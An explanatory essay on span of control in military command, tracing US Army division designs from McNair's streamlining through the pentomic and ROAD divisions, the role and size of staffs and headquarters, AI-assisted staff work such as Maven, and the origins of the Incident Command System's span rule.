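By 1942 McNair headed Army Ground Forces, which organized and trained the Army's combat units in the United States. He thought the triangular division was again growing larger than it needed to be, and wrote that "every proposal which increases overhead must be resisted". His solution, which he called streamlining, was to remove whatever a division did not need all the time. Corps and armies would keep the removed units in pools and lend them to divisions as needed.

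Ney describes a rule of thumb that if a weapon could cover a wider front than a unit held, it went to the next level up. A 60 mm mortar could cover a wider front than a platoon held, so the company kept the mortars. The Army pooled tanks, tank destroyers and antiaircraft guns above the division partly because the enemy tended to attack with tanks and aircraft in large numbers, and guns scattered among all the divisions would be too weak to stop such an attack.

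McNair's stated aims were to save manpower and shipping space and to keep divisions mobile. But pooling also limited what a division commander had to control from day to day. He did not have to train, supply or find work for an antiaircraft battalion during weeks without air attacks. His span of control could stay small in quiet periods and grow for a particular battle.

McNair took the idea furthest in the armored division. In 1943 the Army removed the division's regiments, leaving it with three battalions each of tanks, infantry and artillery. The division commander could divide these between two subordinate headquarters, called combat commands, and change the mix for each operation. McNair said a commander could build the division up from about 11,000 men to 20,000 by adding battalions. If the commander assigned the new battalions to his combat commands, his span of control did not grow.

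In practice, the pools emptied because infantry divisions needed tanks so often that nearly every separate tank battalion stayed attached to one more or less permanently. The division commander therefore still had to direct the extra units, but without the benefits of having them as a permanent part of his division.

After the war in Europe, the Army set up a General Board to study how its divisions had performed. A committee of nineteen officers collected questionnaires from more than fifty experienced commanders and held a conference with General George Patton and others. Ney reports that the committee was reluctant to add units because it valued flexibility and mobility. It still concluded that a division should permanently include the supporting units it nearly always had to borrow. Permanent units worked better with the rest of the division, knew its standing procedures and had higher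 morale. They probably also take less of a general's attention than borrowed units, which he has to get to know while fighting.

The Army concluded from its postwar analysis that streamlining had gone too far, according to the Combat Studies Institute. By 1949 the division had an authorized strength of 18,804, nearly as many people as the square division of 1920. It had its own tank battalion, a tank company in each infantry regiment, antiaircraft artillery, and more engineers and supply troops.

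The General Board had wanted to go further and give each division a full tank regiment, which would have left the division commander directing four regiments with no brigades in between. It also judged the existing command and staff organization of division headquarters satisfactory. These opinions were not based on trials, but they came from officers who had just fought a war with triangular divisions and evidently thought a general could handle more than three regiments. The Army kept three until the mid-1950s, when the pentomic division replaced them with five smaller units.

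## The pentomic division and the return to three brigades

In October 1956 the US Army announced an infantry division with five fighting units under its general instead of three, and with no regiments or battalions. The Army finished converting to this "pentomic" design in June 1958, but by May 1964 it had reorganized again into divisions with three brigades. No pentomic division ever fought, but the Army learned something from running them for several years about what happens when generals and colonels have more units to direct.

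### Scattering to survive

After the Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb in 1949, a division that massed its regiments for an attack in the usual way would be a worthwhile nuclear target. James Gavin, whose committee had settled on the nine-man squad in 1946, tried out dispersed formations in 1953 as a corps commander in Germany. *The Airborne Mafia* (2025), a history of the paratroop generals who shaped the Army in the 1950s, quotes him as wanting to break the division into "units you are not afraid of losing to one blast".

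These units would stay apart, come together to attack, and scatter again before the enemy could aim at them. *The Pentomic Transition* (Byler, 2020) reports that General Maxwell Taylor, who became Chief of Staff in 1955, expected a "checkerboard disposition of units" with wide gaps between them. According to *Pentomic Doctrine* (Smith, 1994), a division in the Second World War could hold about seven kilometers of front. In staff college exercises of the 1950s, it held an area fifteen kilometers wide and fifteen deep, and doctrine allowed gaps of six to nine kilometers between units.

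Dispersal can either increase or reduce the number of units a general can control. While the units are apart, each fights its own battle, so he can leave most of them alone and could probably command five or more without much trouble. When they come together, he has to coordinate all their movements at once, quickly and at long range. Urwick had applied his limit of five or six only to subordinates whose work interlocks, and the work of the dispersed units would interlock most during an attack.

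The Army also had financial reasons for the change. President Eisenhower's government relied on nuclear bombers to deter the Soviet Union, and the Army's budget shrank from $16 billion in 1953 to $9.3 billion in 1961. Kedzior thinks Taylor wanted lean divisions so that he could keep as many as possible, and wanted them to look modern enough to win back some of the money. The word "pentomic" joins the Greek for five to "atomic", and Taylor himself called it a "Madison Avenue adjective".

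### Five battle groups

The new division had five battle groups, each under a colonel. A battle group was larger than a battalion and much smaller than a regiment, and its companies reported directly to the colonel. The table compares the first version of the new division with the division it replaced. Its figures come from Terpeluk's Army War College paper, *Lessons from the Past and a Vision of the Future* (1995), or from simple multiplication.

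| | Triangular division, mid-1950s | Pentomic division, 1957 |
|---|---|---|
| Officers and men | 17,459 | 13,748 |
| Infantry units under the general | 3 regiments | 5 battle groups |
| Officers and men in each | 3,520 | 1,427 |
| Levels between the general and a company commander | 2 | 1 |
| Infantry headquarters at those levels | 12 | 5 |
| Rifle companies | 27 | 20 |
| Rifle platoons | 81 | 80 |
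| Men in rifle squads | 2,187 | 2,640 |

A pentomic division could lose a whole battle group to an atomic bomb and still have four left. Its commander also had more ways to divide his force than the commander of a triangular division, who usually put two regiments forward and kept one in reserve.

On paper, the flatter structure reduced manpower as its supporters had promised. The division shrank by a fifth but kept almost the same number of rifle platoons, because the cuts fell on headquarters, staffs and supply troops. The number of riflemen rose only because the Army had just enlarged the squad from nine men to eleven, while the number of squads hardly changed.

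In a later version, each battle group had five rifle companies instead of four, and each company had three rifle platoons instead of four. This widened the colonel's span and narrowed the captain's, and the division now had 75 rifle platoons.

### The case for five

The planners' main argument was that radios had improved. In 1954 two divisions, the 1st Armored in Texas and the 47th Infantry in Georgia, tested better communications equipment. According to the Combat Studies Institute, the results "seemed to suggest" that a general could now control five units in the field instead of three.

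The paratroop generals could also rely on their own experience. *The Airborne Mafia* points out that each American airborne division in Normandy had four infantry regiments, and that the 101st Airborne Division directed five separate maneuver units during the Battle of the Bulge. In Korea in 1953, Taylor experimented with South Korean divisions of five units. These precedents support a span of five for a general, but they don't show whether a colonel could manage without battalions, because the regiments in the Second World War had battalion commanders to direct their companies.

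Before adopting the pentomic division, the Army tested another design, the Atomic Field Army, in Exercises Follow Me and Blue Bolt in February 1955. Its infantry division had seven battalions and no regiments. The exercises exposed problems of command and control, and the Infantry School wanted to restore a level of command between the general and the battalions. The division also turned out to need a larger staff and an eighth battalion. Another battalion would have widened the general's span of control further, so whoever proposed it presumably blamed the small staff more than the number of units for the problems.

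Later that year the Army tried a revised version in Exercise Sagebrush, which involved more than 100,000 soldiers. Observers found "no marked improvement" over the triangular division, and the Continental Army Command went back to three regiments. These exercises were poor tests even of atomic warfare. Kedzior notes that commanders in Follow Me and Blue Bolt could not call for unscripted nuclear strikes, and that the umpires at Sagebrush did not count casualties from fallout.

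Taylor rejected the Atomic Field Army because he wanted something smaller and simpler. He chose another study, which the Army had earlier turned down, that proposed a division of five battle groups and only 8,600 men. He approved it in June 1956 over the objections of the staff college at Fort Leavenworth, and replaced the college's commandant the following month. The 101st Airborne Division tested a modified version, and the Army then enlarged the design for its ordinary infantry divisions.

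None of this compared three units with five under the same general. The Texas tests of the 1930s also didn't compare different numbers of units under the same general, but the triangular division removed one level of command and added only one infantry unit to the general's span. The pentomic division added two infantry units and also changed the colonel's job.

### What the commanders actually had to direct

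The figure of five understated the division commander's span of control. According to the Combat Studies Institute, division commanders were swamped by the communications and activities of sixteen subordinate units, only five of which were battle groups.

The general's load probably grew less than this suggests. By a similar count, about eleven units had reported to the commander of the first triangular division. By 1949 the division also had a tank battalion and antiaircraft artillery, which may have brought the total to thirteen. If so, the number of units reporting to the general rose from about thirteen to sixteen, although his infantry units increased from three to five and were much farther apart.

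The colonel's job changed more. In the later version, he had seven units of his own: five rifle companies, a mortar battery and a reconnaissance platoon. The division lent him tanks and howitzers, since the battle group had none. Kedzior writes that a howitzer battery was attached to each battle group so often that it almost belonged to the group, and that tank and engineer companies were attached in a similar way. Adding the howitzer battery and tank company makes nine units, and the engineer company makes ten. Colonel David Hackworth, in a memoir quoted by Army Times, remembered "at least nine maneuver elements" and thought this was too many for most colonels of the day.

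Regimental commanders had also directed more than their nominal three battalions. A regiment's colonel had a tank company and a service company as well, and he often worked with artillery. But his battalion commanders handled the rifle companies. Each usually had three of these and a heavy weapons company. The colonel of a battle group did the work of both a regimental and a battalion commander, with more companies than a battalion and fewer people to help him.

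The Army had used a similar structure in the Civil War, when a regiment usually had ten or twelve companies and no battalions. Terpeluk explains that this worked because the regiment fought on a front of 50 to 100 yards, where every soldier could see the colonel. As rifles and artillery improved, troops had to spread out. Ney (1968), in *Evolution of the US Army Infantry Battalion*, reports that by the 1890s military thinkers believed no one could control ten companies in combat, and in 1898 the Army gave each regiment three battalions. Sixty years later it removed the battalions and asked a colonel to direct nine or ten subordinate units on a front of 5,000 yards. Unlike a colonel in the 1890s, he had a radio, and his control of these units depended heavily on how well it worked.

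### Why the division failed

Many officers disliked the pentomic division. General Paul Freeman, a former head of the Continental Army Command, said he shuddered whenever he thought of it and thanked God that the Army had never taken it to war. Gavin, who had done much to inspire it, called it "really a mess". The Continental Army Command evaluated the division favorably, but units in Germany, which would have had to fight the Soviet army, found it inadequate.

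Gavin complained about the artillery. The first version of the division had nine batteries, compared with twelve in the triangular division, and one of them fired the Honest John, a rocket that could carry a nuclear warhead. The Army later raised the number to twelve, but the Seventh Army, the American field army in Germany, still thought the division had too little conventional and atomic firepower. The new arrangement also gave up the central direction of fire that had made American artillery so effective in the Second World War.

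The division also could not move as its doctrine required. Infantry that had to gather and scatter quickly needed armored carriers, but Kedzior writes that the division had enough for only one battle group at a time, while Terpeluk says two. For supply, the battle group relied on a platoon in its headquarters company to do work that had taken a whole service company in a regiment, and commanders ended up taking infantrymen from their units to help.

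The planners had justified the wider span by counting on radios that never arrived in the form they expected. According to Smith, the doctrine needed a network that covered the whole area and that any unit could join while moving. No such system existed, and the Army never funded one. In 1957 it put 43 percent of its research and development budget into missiles and nuclear weapons. The planners had also cut the staffs, expecting better equipment to make up for the missing people. Commanders therefore had more units to direct, with fewer officers to help and radios that could not cover the distances.

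Some of the division's equipment shortages widened the span of control, though the division would not have had more howitzers or carriers with a narrower span. The colonel needed borrowed tanks and guns because his battle group had too few heavy weapons of its own. Terpeluk adds that a battle group was weaker than a regiment, so the division often had to combine more battle groups to get the same effect, which made more work for the general and his staff.

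Historians and officers have ranked the causes differently. Terpeluk blames command and control above all in his introduction, but later says that a lack of mobility did the most damage. Ney says the Army gave up the battle group mainly because it expected the group to do badly in small, unconventional wars. This fits the timing, since President Kennedy took office in 1961 and wanted forces that could fight without nuclear weapons.

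Eliminating the battalions also left lieutenant colonels, who had commanded them, with far fewer chances to command. General William DePuy later judged that this flaw "turned out to be lethal for purely institutional reasons". In 1920, officers had worried about losing the brigadiers' posts for much the same reason.

One piece of evidence does point to span in particular. Lieutenant General Clyde Eddleman, who commanded the Seventh Army in the late 1950s, grouped his battle groups into makeshift brigades. This restored a level of command that the official design had left out, much as the Sears managers had added supervisors to their stores. Eddleman could not issue radios or artillery that did not exist, but he could make this change, and he evidently thought it was worth the extra headquarters.

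### Brigades that could grow and shrink

Eddleman became the Army's Vice Chief of Staff and in December 1960 ordered a new study of the division. He had watched the West German army build divisions around three brigades, with battalions that the division could move between them. American armored divisions had worked similarly since 1943 and had kept their three combat commands throughout the pentomic years. The new design, called ROAD (Reorganization Objective Army Divisions), extended this arrangement to the whole Army. Kennedy announced it in May 1961.

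A ROAD division had three brigade headquarters, and no battalion belonged permanently to any of them. The general assigned each brigade between two and five battalions, depending on the task. An infantry division had eight infantry and two tank battalions. For an attack, its general might give five to the brigade making the main effort, three to a second, and two to a third in a quiet sector. If a higher headquarters lent him five more battalions, he could bring every brigade up to five and still have only three brigade commanders to direct.

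The battalions were self-sufficient and built to a common pattern, which made them easy to move from one brigade to another. They also restored the level of command between the colonel and the companies. A brigade commander with five battalions had a wide span of control, but each battalion had its own commander and staff to oversee its companies.

ROAD narrowed the division's span of control in combat but not in administration. Brigades directed only the fighting, and each battalion reported straight to division headquarters on administrative matters. An infantry division headquarters therefore had ten battalions reporting to it for administration, besides its support units. A headquarters can deal with many units in turn on administrative questions because these can usually wait a few hours, whereas in battle several commanders may need a decision in the same few minutes.

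The division also had a new support command, which put all supply and technical units under one officer. This arrangement resembled the supply post that McNair had wanted to abolish in 1937, but this time the Army accepted the extra layer so that fewer people would report to the general.

The Army tested ROAD more carefully than the pentomic design. In February 1962 it formed two new divisions, the 1st Armored and the 5th Infantry, and trained them in stages from individual soldiers up to the whole division. Evaluators used detailed questionnaires for each type of unit. That summer, Major General Ralph Haines, who commanded the 1st Armored, reported that ROAD was more flexible than the pentomic division and that the support command worked well.

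He was much less pleased with his radios. The battalions' sets had too short a range and too few frequencies, and sets in different units did not work together. The main radio at division headquarters took too long to operate, and its 45-foot antenna was easy to see. Yet the evaluators still thought the organization could do its job. This suggests a division with an extra level of command can function with radios that would be inadequate for a flatter one. It is not proof, because ROAD also made many other changes, including doubling the number of aircraft and requiring 2 percent more people than the old divisions.

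The Army took ROAD divisions into combat in Vietnam, which it never did with pentomic divisions. Commanders in Vietnam adjusted their units further, but the Army kept ROAD as its standard design until 1983.

Span probably explains a good part of why pentomic units were hard to run, especially for the colonels. It explains much less of why they would have struggled to win a conventional battle, and the change of strategy in 1961 might have ended the pentomic division even if its commanders had coped well. The Army widened the general's span, removed the battalions, cut the staffs and failed to buy the radios all at once, so nobody can say how a general would have managed with five full regiments and a proper staff. The experience is therefore weak support for Terpeluk's claim that five major units have "proven to be too many" for a division, which leads him to recommend four. Nor does it refute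 Bulen (2003), who argues in *Maximizing Command and Control* that commanders in the Second World War routinely directed up to five units and that the usual limit of three has no firm basis.

### The proposal to revive it

In 2025 Jonathan Moore, a retired civil servant from the British Ministry of Defence, proposed bringing back something like the pentomic division as a defense against drones. His essay in the U.S. Army magazine *Armor* starts from the war in Ukraine, where drones quickly find any force larger than a company and artillery then hits it. An army can't break through without massing its forces, so the war turns into one of attrition. Moore sees the same dilemma as in the 1950s, with drones and precise long-range fire in place of atomic bombs.

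He proposes building battle groups from dispersed companies that come together only when needed. Many small attacks across a wide front would force the defender to choose which to stop. If one succeeded, nearby companies would move toward it, and fresh companies would continue the attack when the first were exhausted.

Moore acknowledges that directing five combat units, at both the division and the battle group level, was difficult with the technology of the time. He thinks technology has since solved much of this, because even the smallest unit can now scout and strike with its own drones, and commanders have a clearer picture of the battle. Advocates of networked forces had made similar claims about the whole military hierarchy since the late 1990s. Moore does not support his claim with a trial. If his battle groups borrowed tanks, artillery and engineers as the original ones did, their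 commanders would again have nine or ten units to direct instead of five.

Moore also lists difficulties of his own. Troops who break into a position in Ukraine have to take cover at once, which gives the defender time to close the gap. Supplies may not reach scattered companies, so an army might have to replace a battle group rather than resupply it when it runs out of fuel and ammunition, which would take many battle groups. The original pentomic division belonged to an army of conscripts with large reserves, and Moore doubts that small professional forces could keep up such a fight.

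An Army Times report on the proposal in October 2025 raised an objection that bears more directly on span. Dispersed companies have to act on their own judgment, since a colonel with nine or ten units cannot guide each one. Moore agrees that success would take "a high level of initiative". But armies lose experienced leaders as a war goes on. The German army's tactics had become rigid by 1944, and Ukrainian commanders fell back on Soviet methods after heavy casualties. The 1950s Army had a version of this problem even in peacetime. *The Airborne Mafia* describes it as overcontrolled and oversupervised, and argues that it copied the paratroopers' organization without their habit of letting junior leaders decide. A colonel who can manage ten companies under experienced captains may be unable to manage that many once the captains' replacements need his guidance.

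## How a staff lets one commander direct more units

The pentomic planners gave generals and colonels more units to direct but cut their staffs. Staff officers gather information, plan and write orders for a commander, but they do not command his units. In *The Brain of an Army*, an account of the German general staff first published in 1890, Wilkinson explained that staff officers relieve a general of detail, act as his confidential secretaries, and represent him in places where he cannot be. A staff can reduce the time that each unit takes up, which may let a general direct more of them. It does not itself change his span of control, because his subordinate commanders still take their orders from him.

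### One report and one order

If a brigade reports that ten enemy tanks are crossing a bridge, a duty officer at division headquarters logs the time, the place and the sender. Intelligence officers compare the report with others, because a second brigade may have seen the same tanks from the other bank, and the general might otherwise think he faced twenty. They set aside details he does not need and combine the rest with drone pictures and what they already know about the enemy.

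Other officers work out the division's options, which might be to send its reserve brigade to the bridge, shell the bridge, or let the tanks cross into an ambush. Supply officers check whether the reserve has enough fuel to get there, and artillery officers check whether the guns have enough shells. The general then hears about the tanks and the options together, and chooses an option.

The staff write an order that tells each unit what to do, when and why, and where its boundaries with its neighbors are. They send it out, make sure every unit has understood it, and follow the reserve's progress. If the reserve is twenty minutes late, they can change the artillery's timing themselves, but if the tanks have turned back, the staff go back to the general because the reason for his decision no longer applies.

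The general can delegate most of these steps to his staff. He still has to tell them what he wants to achieve, choose an option, accept the losses it may bring, and deal with his subordinate commanders. *The Graveyard of Command Posts* (Beagle, Slider and Arrol, 2023) quotes an Army manual as stating that "the commander alone exercises command". In practice the division between staff work and command is less clear, since a staff officer who leaves out an option has already made part of the decision.

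A calculation with invented figures shows how this affects span. Suppose a commander spends ten minutes an hour reading and checking each unit's reports, and another five making decisions about the unit and talking to its leader. On his own, he can direct 60 / (10 + 5) = 4 units. With a staff that cuts the reading to one minute per unit but takes fifteen minutes an hour to supervise, he can direct (60 − 15) / (1 + 5) = 7.5, or seven whole units. If supervising the staff takes thirty minutes, the number falls to five. Even if the staff did all the reading and needed no supervision, he could direct at most twelve units, because he would still have to spend five minutes on each.

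### From Berthier to the numbered sections

George Washington acted as his own chief engineer and head of intelligence, according to Siltman's Army War College paper *Too Thin on Top* (2006). Napoleon had more help from his principal staff officer, Louis-Alexandre Berthier, who had trained under Pierre de Bourcet, the director of a staff school at Grenoble from 1764 to 1771. *Napoleon's transition to a staff model* says that before each important decision, Bourcet wrote a memorandum analyzing the situation and recommending a course of action with his reasons. Staff officers still write documents of this kind. Napoleon's own staff was highly personal and differed from modern ones, according to Citizendium's *Napoleonic military staff*, although military writers often call today's staffs "Napoleonic".

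The Prussian army made staff work a specialty. It assigned everything that directly concerned fighting to a general staff whose officers trained for it in peacetime, and kept administration and discipline separate. Wilkinson thought the British army could not train its staff properly because it had divided their duties by accident, leaving each branch with tasks that had little in common. Helmuth von Moltke, a former chief of the Prussian general staff, agreed with him that nobody could improvise a staff when war broke out. He added that the staff had to know its future commander and have his confidence.

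The US Army created a general staff in 1903. When Pershing sailed for Europe in May 1917, he took a staff of 190, including drivers and clerks, and they worked out their procedures on the job. After the war, a board under Major General James Harbord recommended a permanent arrangement based on British and French practice. It had a War Plans Division and four numbered sections: G-1 for personnel, G-2 for intelligence, G-3 for operations and training, and G-4 for supply. The typical staff now has nine sections, according to *Rethink Napoleonic Staff* (Jensen and Strohmeyer, 2025), a report from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS). The additions cover plans, communications, training, budgets and relations with civilians.

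### Chiefs of staff and deputies

A general with five units and nine section heads would have fourteen people reporting directly to him, but putting a chief of staff in charge of the sections reduces that to six. The chief also settles disagreements before they reach the general. If the operations officer wants to attack at dawn and the supply officer cannot deliver the fuel until noon, the chief has them work out a plan they can both carry out.

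In practice, a commander can hand over even the choice between options, as long as he takes responsibility for the result. As chief of staff, Moltke drafted the orders for the whole Prussian army in the wars of 1866 and 1870–71, but he had no authority to issue them, so they went out in the king's name. Because the king always accepted his drafts, Wilkinson considered the generalship of both campaigns to be Moltke's alone.

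Lord Roberts, a senior British general, doubted that this would work elsewhere. He wrote to Wilkinson that it had depended on Moltke, an exceptional man whose orders never led to a serious defeat. A defeat, or a subordinate commander more capable than Moltke, might have broken the arrangement. Roberts had once been sent as chief of staff to keep a commander "straight", and he did not want to do it again. Wilkinson also expected a professional general to resent an assistant who guided him, while a king with many other duties had more reason to accept one.

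A deputy commander takes over units instead of staff sections. A general with ten units might give his deputy the four that handle supply and support, leaving the general to direct six units and the deputy. If the deputy commands those four, the general has added an echelon, and orders take longer to reach them. If the deputy only watches over them, their commanders have two bosses and will probably still take anything important to the general.

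### What a staff costs

Jim Storr, a former British infantry officer who spent years studying command posts, describes a plan for a community project in Baghdad that needed a brigadier general's approval. The corps headquarters there took six days to organize and hold the necessary briefings. On the fifth day, someone noticed that an insurgent militia was already doing the same thing, and the headquarters had to drop the plan. In *Ten Years Observing Command And Control*, Storr (2015) blames such delays partly on the size of headquarters.

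He draws on Brooks's law, an observation from software projects that adding people can make the work slower. More people can divide a job into smaller parts, but each of them needs briefing. Suppose a plan takes 50 hours of work and someone must brief each planner in turn for half an hour. Then *n* planners finish in 50/*n* + *n*/2 hours. Five planners take 12.5 hours and ten take 10 hours, but forty take more than 21.

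A staff can also distort the information it passes on. Storr complains that some senior staff officers tell commanders what they want to hear, and that staffs paste long passages from a higher headquarters' orders into their own instead of summarizing them. Long orders take subordinate commanders longer to read, so a staff that saves its general time may be using up theirs. During the Falklands War of 1982, the British sent their messages in Morse code, which forced staff officers to think about what subordinates needed to know.

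Some staff work may also have no effect on the fighting. One head of planning in Afghanistan worked up to 16 hours and issued up to ten short orders a day. Only about one order in fifteen changed anything for the troops, even something as small as a single infantry section's task. Storr thinks a corps headquarters probably needs one general and a colonel as chief of staff, with perhaps one other senior officer when it deploys. He has watched many headquarters, but he relies mainly on examples and does not compare a small staff with a large one on the same operation.

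### Why headquarters grow

Conrad Crane and John Bonin of the Army War College take the opposite view in *The Next Task Force Smith*, published in War on the Rocks. They argue that modern war needs large headquarters, and that governments which cut them in peacetime have to rebuild them in a hurry when war comes.

| Date | Headquarters | People | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1862 | Robert E. Lee's army | 12, plus couriers | Siltman |
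| May 1917 | Pershing's force, on leaving for Europe | 190 | Siltman |
| Just before the Gulf War | Third Army | 222 | War on the Rocks |
| February 1991 | Third Army | Over 1,000 | War on the Rocks |
| Late 2001 | Central Command | 1,199, then 1,246 more | War on the Rocks |
| February 2002 | Third Army | Over 1,200 | War on the Rocks |
| 2003 | V Corps, on taking over in Iraq | 280, later authorized for over 1,000 | War on the Rocks |

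These headquarters had different jobs, and the figures do not all count the same kinds of people. The count of twelve for Lee, for example, leaves out specialists such as his chief of artillery. The Third Army figures are easier to compare with one another. Its headquarters supervised over 300,000 soldiers in 1991. In 2002 the headquarters was larger, although far fewer soldiers were fighting in Afghanistan, so the number of troops cannot explain its size.

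The military historian Martin van Creveld offered a broader explanation in *Command in War* (1985). Commanders want certainty about the enemy, the ground and their own forces. They learn more through better communications, but these also let forces spread out and specialize, which gives commanders more to find out. Each new source of information requires people to run it and interpret the results, and those results raise further questions. A commander can limit how much he needs to know by giving his units separate tasks and the means to carry them out. Van Creveld concluded that armies had usually improved command by working around the limits of existing technology, and less often by adopting more advanced technology.

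Lee, by contrast, commanded with a small staff. He gave his subordinates broad orders, trusted them to understand his purpose, and rarely checked their reports. But Siltman adds that Lee was short of experienced staff officers and thought the existing kinds of staff inadequate, so he may not have worked this way by choice.

Supporters of large headquarters also cite van Creveld. Siltman, whose project Crane advised, reads him as saying that complex modern war requires larger and more capable staffs. Crane and Bonin read him as showing that headquarters grew in response to the complications of war. These readings fit part of his argument, but they leave out the possibility of reorganizing a force so that its headquarters has less to do.

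A headquarters can also be too small for its job. V Corps could not manage postwar Iraq with 280 people. *Command*, a Times Higher Education review of a book by the military sociologist Anthony King, reports his view that brigade headquarters were too small to coordinate local security forces, deal with political leaders, or sustain a long campaign. If the staff cannot do this work, it falls to the commander or goes undone.

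Growth does not show that all the new work is useful, however, and one of Crane and Bonin's own examples suggests that some of it is not. In the 1970s General Creighton Abrams cut the Army's central operations staff from between 500 and 600 people to about 350, with no apparent loss of capability. Within a couple of years it had more than 650. Storr (2000), in *Command and Control (C2) Within the Land Component*, questioned whether war had become complex enough since 1945 to explain the growth of headquarters, and by 2015 he reported that many had more than doubled in size in about twelve years.

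The two sides agree that adding untrained people in a crisis does harm. After the first campaign in Afghanistan, a member of the Third Army's staff compared the experience to playing the Super Bowl "with a pickup team". Storr describes a British brigade headquarters that added people for the invasion of Iraq in 2003 and performed badly. The British army decided that this headquarters had been too small and enlarged all its brigade headquarters, but Storr thought it had needed better training.

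### Smaller headquarters after Ukraine

Large headquarters are also easy to find and hit. Ukrainian forces struck Russian command posts around Chornobaivka, an airfield near Kherson, at least 22 times in eight months of 2022. They hit headquarters from regiment to army level and killed the commander of Russia's 49th Combined Arms Army. Beagle and colleagues, all serving US Army officers, warned that tents, antennas, generators and dozens of vehicles made American command posts just as conspicuous. U.S. Army's *Lessons Learned from the Ukrainian Territorial Defense Forces* advises planners to change how they design, place and camouflage command posts because of drones, artillery and electronic warfare.

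Beagle and colleagues propose spreading each headquarters over several small, mobile groups of perhaps three or four vehicles each. A commander could walk into any of them and get the information he needed. They accept that, with current equipment, a smaller command post is less effective. It has fewer specialists, less endurance, and less room for officers to talk face to face. A commander with fewer officers beside him has to filter more reports himself or rely on staff elsewhere over radio links that the enemy can jam or trace.

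A smaller staff might also discourage meddling. The same officers say that American command posts faced no enemy who could threaten them for twenty years, and grew so large and well connected that commanders could micromanage their subordinates. Some armies have already made cuts. Storr wrote in a paper for a NATO symposium that every formation and battle group in the Australian Army had "culled" its organization and processes within the past year. He was still arguing for smaller headquarters in a lecture reported by the Royal Signals Institution's *Something Rotten* (2026). The strikes in Ukraine show that large command posts are dangerous, but not whether a smaller one can direct as many units equally well.

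### Giving staff work to AI

If software did more of the staff's work, a headquarters could shrink without leaving the commander to do everything himself. The best evidence comes from targeting, where the US military's Maven Smart System helps with nearly every step from the first report to the check on the result, while people still make the decision. It gathers images and other sensor data, uses computer vision to mark possible targets, and gives them to analysts to check. It then passes requests up the chain of command for approval, sends approved targets to the units that will fire, and stores damage reports.

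*Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco, 2024) reports that the Army's 18th Airborne Corps, using Maven in exercises, matched the performance of the targeting cell from the 2003 invasion of Iraq. The corps needed about 20 people, while the 2003 cell had the help of more than 2,000. That is a large saving, even if an exercise is simpler than an invasion. But targeting is only one part of a staff's work, and the result does not show that a general could direct more brigades.

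CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* reports that Maven helped American forces strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the 2026 war in Iran, ten times what had been possible before. That figure doesn't measure how well the targets were chosen. Probasco writes that Army leaders hope to reach 1,000 good targeting decisions an hour, including decisions not to fire. One person making them all would have 3.6 seconds for each. To give each decision real thought, the Army would have to divide them among many people or have commanders approve whole categories of target in advance.

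In 2026, researchers at CSET, which published Probasco's study, proposed using similar software for resupplying artillery units with ammunition and for planning air missions, which now takes 72 hours. They think the main obstacle is access to data, because much of it is in slides and spreadsheets that only one unit can see. Myers (2026), in *The Army wants its units to use more data*, found in November that many units were still not organized to use data.

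Other proposals would change the whole staff. Jensen and Strohmeyer describe three designs built around AI agents, which are programs that can pursue a goal with some independence. The "Networked" staff keeps today's sections but gives each its own agent, and a few officers check the results. In the "Relational" staff, groups of agents write competing plans and the commander chooses between them. In the "Adaptive" staff, a small team of officers works with a planning agent. Other agents test the plans against supplies, readiness and enemy movements, and send back corrections.

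The Relational design removes most of the section heads but gives the commander more plans to judge. In *Agentic Warfare and the Future of Military Operations*, Jensen and Strohmeyer acknowledge that it could fail if the commander lacks the experience to ask the right questions. They favor the Adaptive design, mainly because ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude all rated it best when asked how each staff would cope with a Chinese blockade, missile campaign or landing. They also held workshops with officers, but the ratings are the models' opinions of the designs, not results from headquarters that used them. Jensen and Strohmeyer call for a long program of experiments. They disclose that the Pentagon's AI office supported the project and that Strohmeyer works for Scale AI, whose software they used.

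Jensen also argues in *AI is about to reshape command structures* (Defense One, 2025) that adding people to headquarters has brought diminishing returns and made coordination harder. AI agents might avoid some of this, because they can share information faster than officers can brief each other. In *Mission Command’s Asymmetric Advantage Through AI-Driven Data Management* (2025), Matei and Reed propose using AI to condense reports going up the chain of command and guidance going down. This could save a commander much reading, but he would then depend on the software to keep the details that matter.

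An Army War College wargame in July 2025 showed how officers might use such help. One team had a planning system that ran on OpenAI's GPT-4o. The system proposed a plan that looked sound but ignored limits on resources, and the team based its thinking on that plan. After half an hour the players noticed the problem, but one still deferred to the software, saying, "The machine said it was okay." Wilcox and Metcalf (2026) report in *AI Command and Staff* that the team nearly lost the game because of the mistake, though they call their evidence anecdotal.

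GPT-4o was more than a year old at the time, and newer models are much more capable, so they may make this kind of mistake less often. But officers may check a system less carefully once it is usually right. The commander has less time for his units if he checks its plans himself, and if he leaves the checking to other officers, he has to keep enough officers who could write such plans themselves.

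## Where the Incident Command System's three-to-seven rule came from

The firefighters, foresters and engineers who designed the Incident Command System (ICS) in southern California in the 1970s included a limit on span of control, although they had set out to solve a different problem.

### The fires of 1970

Between September 22 and October 4, 1970, hot, dry winds drove 17 major wildfires across southern California. They burned half a million acres, destroyed nearly 700 buildings and killed 16 people. *FIRESCOPE* (Chase, 1980), a Forest Service report on the research program that followed, describes what went wrong. The fire agencies were willing to help each other, but nobody had an up-to-date picture of the whole region, so nobody could sensibly decide which fire should get the scarce engines and crews. On the firelines, the agencies used many radio frequencies and crowded them with traffic.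 They also had different terms, procedures and ways of organizing the response to a fire.

*History of ICS*, an unofficial account by the training company EMSI, adds that fire engines heading north passed others heading south, and that several agencies set up separate command posts for the same fire.

Chase does not list overloaded supervisors among the problems. Firehouse's *Introduction to Incident Management System*, a later retelling, includes the lack of a basic structure for "chain of command and span of control". Some supervisors in 1970 probably had too many people reporting to them. But Chase helped to manage the program from 1972 and wrote much closer to the events, so his list is better evidence of what the designers thought they were fixing. The limit on span looks more like something they added while building a new organization than a lesson from the fires.

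A House subcommittee recommended $900,000 for research on fire command and control at Riverside, California, and Fort Collins, Colorado. It wanted Riverside to concentrate on detecting and mapping fires from the air. Forest Service researchers and local fire agencies soon decided that they also had to work out how agencies would use this information to plan and act together. The program they started in 1972 became FIRESCOPE, short for Firefighting Resources of Southern California Organized for Potential Emergencies.

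### What FIRESCOPE designed

Seven agencies took part: the Forest Service, California's forestry department and its Office of Emergency Services, the Los Angeles city fire department, and the fire departments of Los Angeles, Santa Barbara and Ventura counties. Five main contractors helped them, including the Aerospace Corporation and the Stanford Research Institute. Chase writes that the program ended up rejecting part or all of the contractors' reports, so Firehouse gives them too much credit when it attributes the whole system to "a group of aerospace engineers".

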